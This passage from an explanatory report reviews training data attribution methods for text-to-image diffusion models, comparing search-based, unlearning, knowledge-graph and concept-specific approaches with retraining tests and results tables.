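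Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, tried to combine the accuracy of unlearning with the speed of a search. They worked with a model trained on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs:

1. They generated 5,000 pictures and used DINO to find the 10,000 most similar training images for each.
2. An improved version of the unlearning method, called AbU+, ranked those candidates by influence. This took 1,250 hours of computing on A100 chips.
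3. They trained a small network to convert DINO's image vectors and CLIP's caption vectors into new vectors, so that the similarity between a generated picture and a training image would predict the image's rank. One time in ten, the network saw a random image from outside the candidates, labelled as least influential.
4. They stored the new vectors for the whole training set. Attributing another picture then takes only a nearest-neighbour search.

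To check the results, the team used a leave-K-out test on 110 new pictures. For each picture and method, they trained a new model without the K highest-ranked training images and measured its loss on the original picture. They also generated the picture again from the same prompt and noise. Separately trained diffusion models tend to generate similar pictures from the same noise, so a large change suggests that the removed images influenced the original.

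| Images removed | Time per picture | Loss, K = 500 (× 10⁻³) | Loss, K = 4,000 (× 10⁻³) | CLIP similarity to original, K = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.51 | 3.47 | 0.785 |
| Closest captions (CLIP) | 9.8 ms | 3.82 | 5.52 | 0.741 |
| DINO and CLIP captions, untrained | 18.6 ms | 4.88 | 8.02 | 0.629 |
| DINO and CLIP captions, trained | 18.7 ms | 5.28 | 9.35 | 0.605 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.44 | 9.59 | 0.644 |
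| AbU+ | 2.28 hours | 5.83 | 10.70 | 0.580 |

The loss columns show the increase over the original model. Generating a picture took 21.5 seconds. Attributing it took about 380 times as long with AbU+ and less than a thousandth as long with the trained search.

Removing random images also raised the loss, so a fair comparison should subtract that increase. After this subtraction, at K = 4,000, the trained search achieved 81% of AbU+'s effect, the untrained search 63% and caption similarity alone 28%. The researchers conclude that text isn't sufficient and that visual content helps identify the images that mattered. But the gain from training the search is modest, since a good image search already finds many of those images.

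On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AbU+'s rankings followed the prompt text much more closely. For a prompt that mentioned "magical owls", the model drew no owls, but the highest-ranked training images were full of them. Retraining Stable Diffusion to check was impractical, so nobody knows whether those images influenced the picture. Such a ranking would probably return tigers for the coach who is "as fierce as a tiger" whether or not the model had drawn one, so it would do little to explain why one seed produced a tiger and another didn't.

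A newer method takes its vectors from the generator's own activations, so the search is at least connected to the model under investigation. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, trained it to imitate a gradient-based method and also got answers within milliseconds. For each of a set of pictures, they removed the top 2% of training images, retrained, and measured how well the resulting changes could be distinguished from those caused by removing random images (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On a collection of paintings, their search scored 0.850 and a plain CLIP image search 0.590. The advantage was much smaller on MSCOCO, 0.748 to 0.704, and this was the only one of their three datasets with text prompts and so the closest to the setting of an ordinary image generator.

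### A readable alternative

All these methods return a list of images but don't show what each one contributed. In *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs*, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model describe every image using a fixed vocabulary of properties, such as a garment's silhouette, material and pattern. These descriptions form a knowledge graph, in which images with the same property connect to the same point. The method ranks training images by the number of properties they share with the generated picture, and a person can see which properties those are.

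The team tested this on a small generator trained on 44,000 fashion photographs. In ten experiments, they removed the highest-ranked images and retrained the generator. The average similarity score fell from 0.534 to 0.500, and to 0.498 with an existing method based on image vectors. Using readable descriptions was therefore almost as accurate, but both drops are small, and the team did not compare them with the effect of removing random images.

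To study style, the researchers compared photographs with versions redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and listed 1,519 properties that the redrawing added. All but 40 also appeared in frames from ten Ghibli films, and each film supplied between 9% and 11% of the matches. The researchers see this as evidence that the generator learned the studio's style broadly rather than copying a few examples.

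A match shows only that both images have the property. There were about 104,000 matches, or roughly 70 for each matched property, so many of the properties must be common. Frames from another studio might therefore have matched nearly as well. The method works on closed products because it needs only the picture and a collection of possible sources, but it can't show that the generator trained on those sources or that they caused the result.

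### When no small set is responsible

Removing 4,000 images takes out 3.4% of the MSCOCO training set, but would take out only 0.001% of the 400 million images searched in the 2025 Stable Diffusion study. If an association comes from a very large number of captioned images, removing a few thousand may not change it.

Suppose 200,000 training images have captions that mention a horse but no rider, and 120,000 of them show a rider. A model that learned these frequencies would add a rider to 60% of its pictures of "a horse". This invented example assumes that attribution works perfectly and returns only images of ridden horses.

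| Ridden horses removed | Images left | Images left with a rider | Share with a rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 60% |
| 4,000 | 196,000 | 116,000 | 59% |
| 40,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 50% |
| 111,000 | 89,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

If 4,000 training images were removed, nearly every generated picture that had a rider would probably still have one. The similar images that remained would be enough to produce the same result, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that the removed ones had no influence.

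Styles may survive even larger removals. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated that three versions of Stable Diffusion needed only 200 to 600 images to imitate an artist's style or a person's face. They compared artists and people with different numbers of training images instead of retraining the models, so the estimate assumes that the subjects are otherwise alike. The training data contained about 213,000 images in Van Gogh's style, and removing 4,000 would still leave about 350 times the upper estimate. For an artist with 700 images, removing a few hundred could be enough to prevent imitation. Attribution should therefore work best for rare associations, but many of the failures, such as red stop signs, involve common ones.

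In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) measured how influence spreads across training images as the training set grows. They built image generators from 22 or 24 small diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged the models' noise estimates. Switching off every model trained on a given image removed all of that image's influence but left some of every other image's. They could therefore regenerate a picture repeatedly, each time removing the influence of a different training image (or, for photographs of celebrities, a different person).

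The larger the training set, the less removing one training image changed the generated picture, even when that image was the one with the largest effect. With a generator of black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 pictures came out exactly the same whichever image was missing. Large groups of training images still matter. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), removing the whole class that a picture belonged to changed the picture's class 93% of the time.

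Dai and Gifford also found that, in large training sets, a training image's resemblance to a generated image is poor evidence that it influenced that image. With 8,192 training digits, some generated digits closely resembled one in the training set, but removing that training digit made no visible difference. They conclude that it played no significant causal role. But it may have played a role that similar digits filled after its removal, and removing one image at a time can't distinguish these possibilities. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their 2024 method, which scores images individually and so misses the combined effects of groups of images.

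### Causes outside the generator's training images

These methods search the generator's training data, but the text encoder usually learned from different data. OpenAI, for example, has not released the data used to train CLIP. Struppek and colleagues found that CLIP had already linked Greek letters with Greece. If a Greek letter in a prompt produces a Greek building, attribution might find the photographs the generator learned to draw such buildings from, but not the captions CLIP learned the link from. T5 was trained only on text, so its associations can't be traced to images. And if GPT-4o's yellow tint came from preference tuning, the relevant data would include people's choices between pictures.

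### Attributing one property at a time

Most methods also rank training images by their influence on the whole picture, while someone investigating a failure usually cares about one part of it. For an unwanted object, one can limit the unlearning to a box around it. Wang and colleagues (2024) did this separately for a motorcycle and a stop sign in the same picture and got different training images for each. The same could be done for a rider on a horse, but a box can't isolate a palette or a drawing style.

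*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) separates concepts by changing the prompt. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, it compares the model's noise estimates for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference represents Pikachu, and training images score highly if learning from them would push the model in that direction.

One test compared two attribution methods, D-TRAK and Concept-TRAK, on a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles and then used to draw a red triangle. D-TRAK's ten highest-ranked training images were all triangles, none of them red. Concept-TRAK returned 80% triangles when the target was the shape and 90% red shapes when it was the colour. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept-TRAK also found separate sets of cat pictures and graffiti for "cat in the style of graffiti art", but this is a single example and was not checked by retraining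 the model.

The newest work suggests that style is easier to attribute than objects. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed one factor in the prompt, recorded how the generator's activations changed over several noise levels, and looked for training images with a similar record. On paintings in five styles, the highest-ranked image had the right style for 90% of pictures and the right object for 30%. The whole-image methods reached at most 23% for style and 0% for objects. An image counted as correct if it shared the property, which doesn't establish that removing it from the training data would change the picture. The researchers name stronger causal validation as future work.

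In another experiment, they deliberately labelled some animal photographs as plants and trained a model on them. In the test that looked for these photographs, they traced pictures of plants, and 38% of the top five images were mislabelled animals, compared with 36% for D-TRAK. Attribution could help developers find bad captions like these and correct or remove them.

Ranking training images would help less when a model draws an actual tiger for "The coach is as fierce as a tiger". One could compare that prompt with "The coach is fierce" and rank the training images by how much they contribute to the difference, but the top results would probably be accurately captioned photographs of tigers. If models draw similes literally because their training captions contain too few similes, the cause is partly a lack of certain examples, and no method that ranks existing images can find the missing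 ones.
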